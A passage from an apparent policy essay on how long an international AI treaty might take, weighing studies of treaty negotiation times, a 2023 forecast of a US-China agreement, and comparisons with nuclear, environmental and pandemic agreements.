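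The two-decade figure comes from one technology, so it is not an average. In *Artificial intelligence and national security*, Nye (2024) accepts that technology moves faster than diplomacy but does not use the figure to excuse delay on AI. He concludes that governments "need to pick up their pace".

### How long treaties take

Statistical studies are more useful for identifying what lengthens talks than for estimating how long a treaty on AI should take. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) examined 168 agreements and found that when an international organisation made the first proposal, security talks lasted longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. A UN proposal on frontier AI might therefore go slowly if the major powers treat it as a security question. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose) examined 88 regional trade agreements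 and found that talks took longer when more countries took part.

*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found that agreements with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. This may be the most useful result for AI. Governments presumably argue less about a commitment they can soon reconsider, and an AI agreement that expired after three years would also partly answer the worry about writing rules too early. But governments may choose short agreements for simpler subjects, in which case the simpler subject would explain the faster negotiation.

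A forecast posted on an online forum in 2023 estimated how long the United States and China would take to sign an agreement regulating dangerous AI training runs. The estimate was about four years, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight, if the two countries negotiated seriously. This period begins when political leaders and the public become alarmed enough to accept costly measures, and the forecaster expected formal talks to follow within months.

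The estimate starts from five groups of past agreements, whose average negotiating times ranged from 2.9 to 9.4 years. The weighted average was 4.5 years, which the forecaster shortened slightly, expecting frightened governments to hurry. Without the slowest group, richer countries' inspection agreements with the IAEA, the average would fall to 3.3 years.

Selection bias affects this estimate too, because all five groups contain only agreements that states completed. The forecaster allowed for this separately by giving serious negotiations only a 40 per cent chance of starting, even after widespread alarm and a determined campaign. If historians date the alarm to the incidents of summer 2026, adding four years gives a signature in 2030. Nothing since then looks like the serious negotiation that the forecast depends on.

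### Where AI falls

Adding nuclear weapons, ozone and climate brings the number of problems compared with AI to twelve. After three years, five had at least a negotiating mandate: nuclear accidents, biological weapons, landmines, pandemics and climate. The other seven, like AI, had none. The median time to a mandate falls between 4.2 years, for ozone, and 7.7 years, for plastics. AI is not late by that standard, and its record would look better if the comparison included more forgotten failures.

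The verdict changes with the reference class, the set of past cases against which AI is judged.

| Reference class | Cases | AI's record after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies the major powers want for military use | Nuclear weapons, cyber operations, autonomous weapons | Normal, and early with a shared scientific report |
| Environmental problems | Ozone, climate, high seas, plastics, forests | Normal, since only climate had a mandate |
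| Weapons that many states were ready to give up | Biological weapons, landmines | Slow |
| Accidents and outbreaks | Nuclear accidents, pandemics | Slow |

The first class is the best guide to limits on what AI systems can do, because the United States and China want those capabilities for themselves. By comparison with that class, the lack of an AI treaty is normal. This does not mean that one is on the way, since talks on cyber and autonomous weapons have produced no binding rules after 28 and 13 years respectively.

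Nuclear accidents are a better guide to incident reporting, and AI governance compares badly with the response to them. The IAEA's board ordered the drafting of a binding duty to report accidents 25 days after Chernobyl. Four months after the attack on Hugging Face in mid-July 2026, the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel, but nobody has been given a mandate to draft a similar duty for AI. A slower response is understandable, because the attack did far less damage than Chernobyl and there was no AI agency to take charge.
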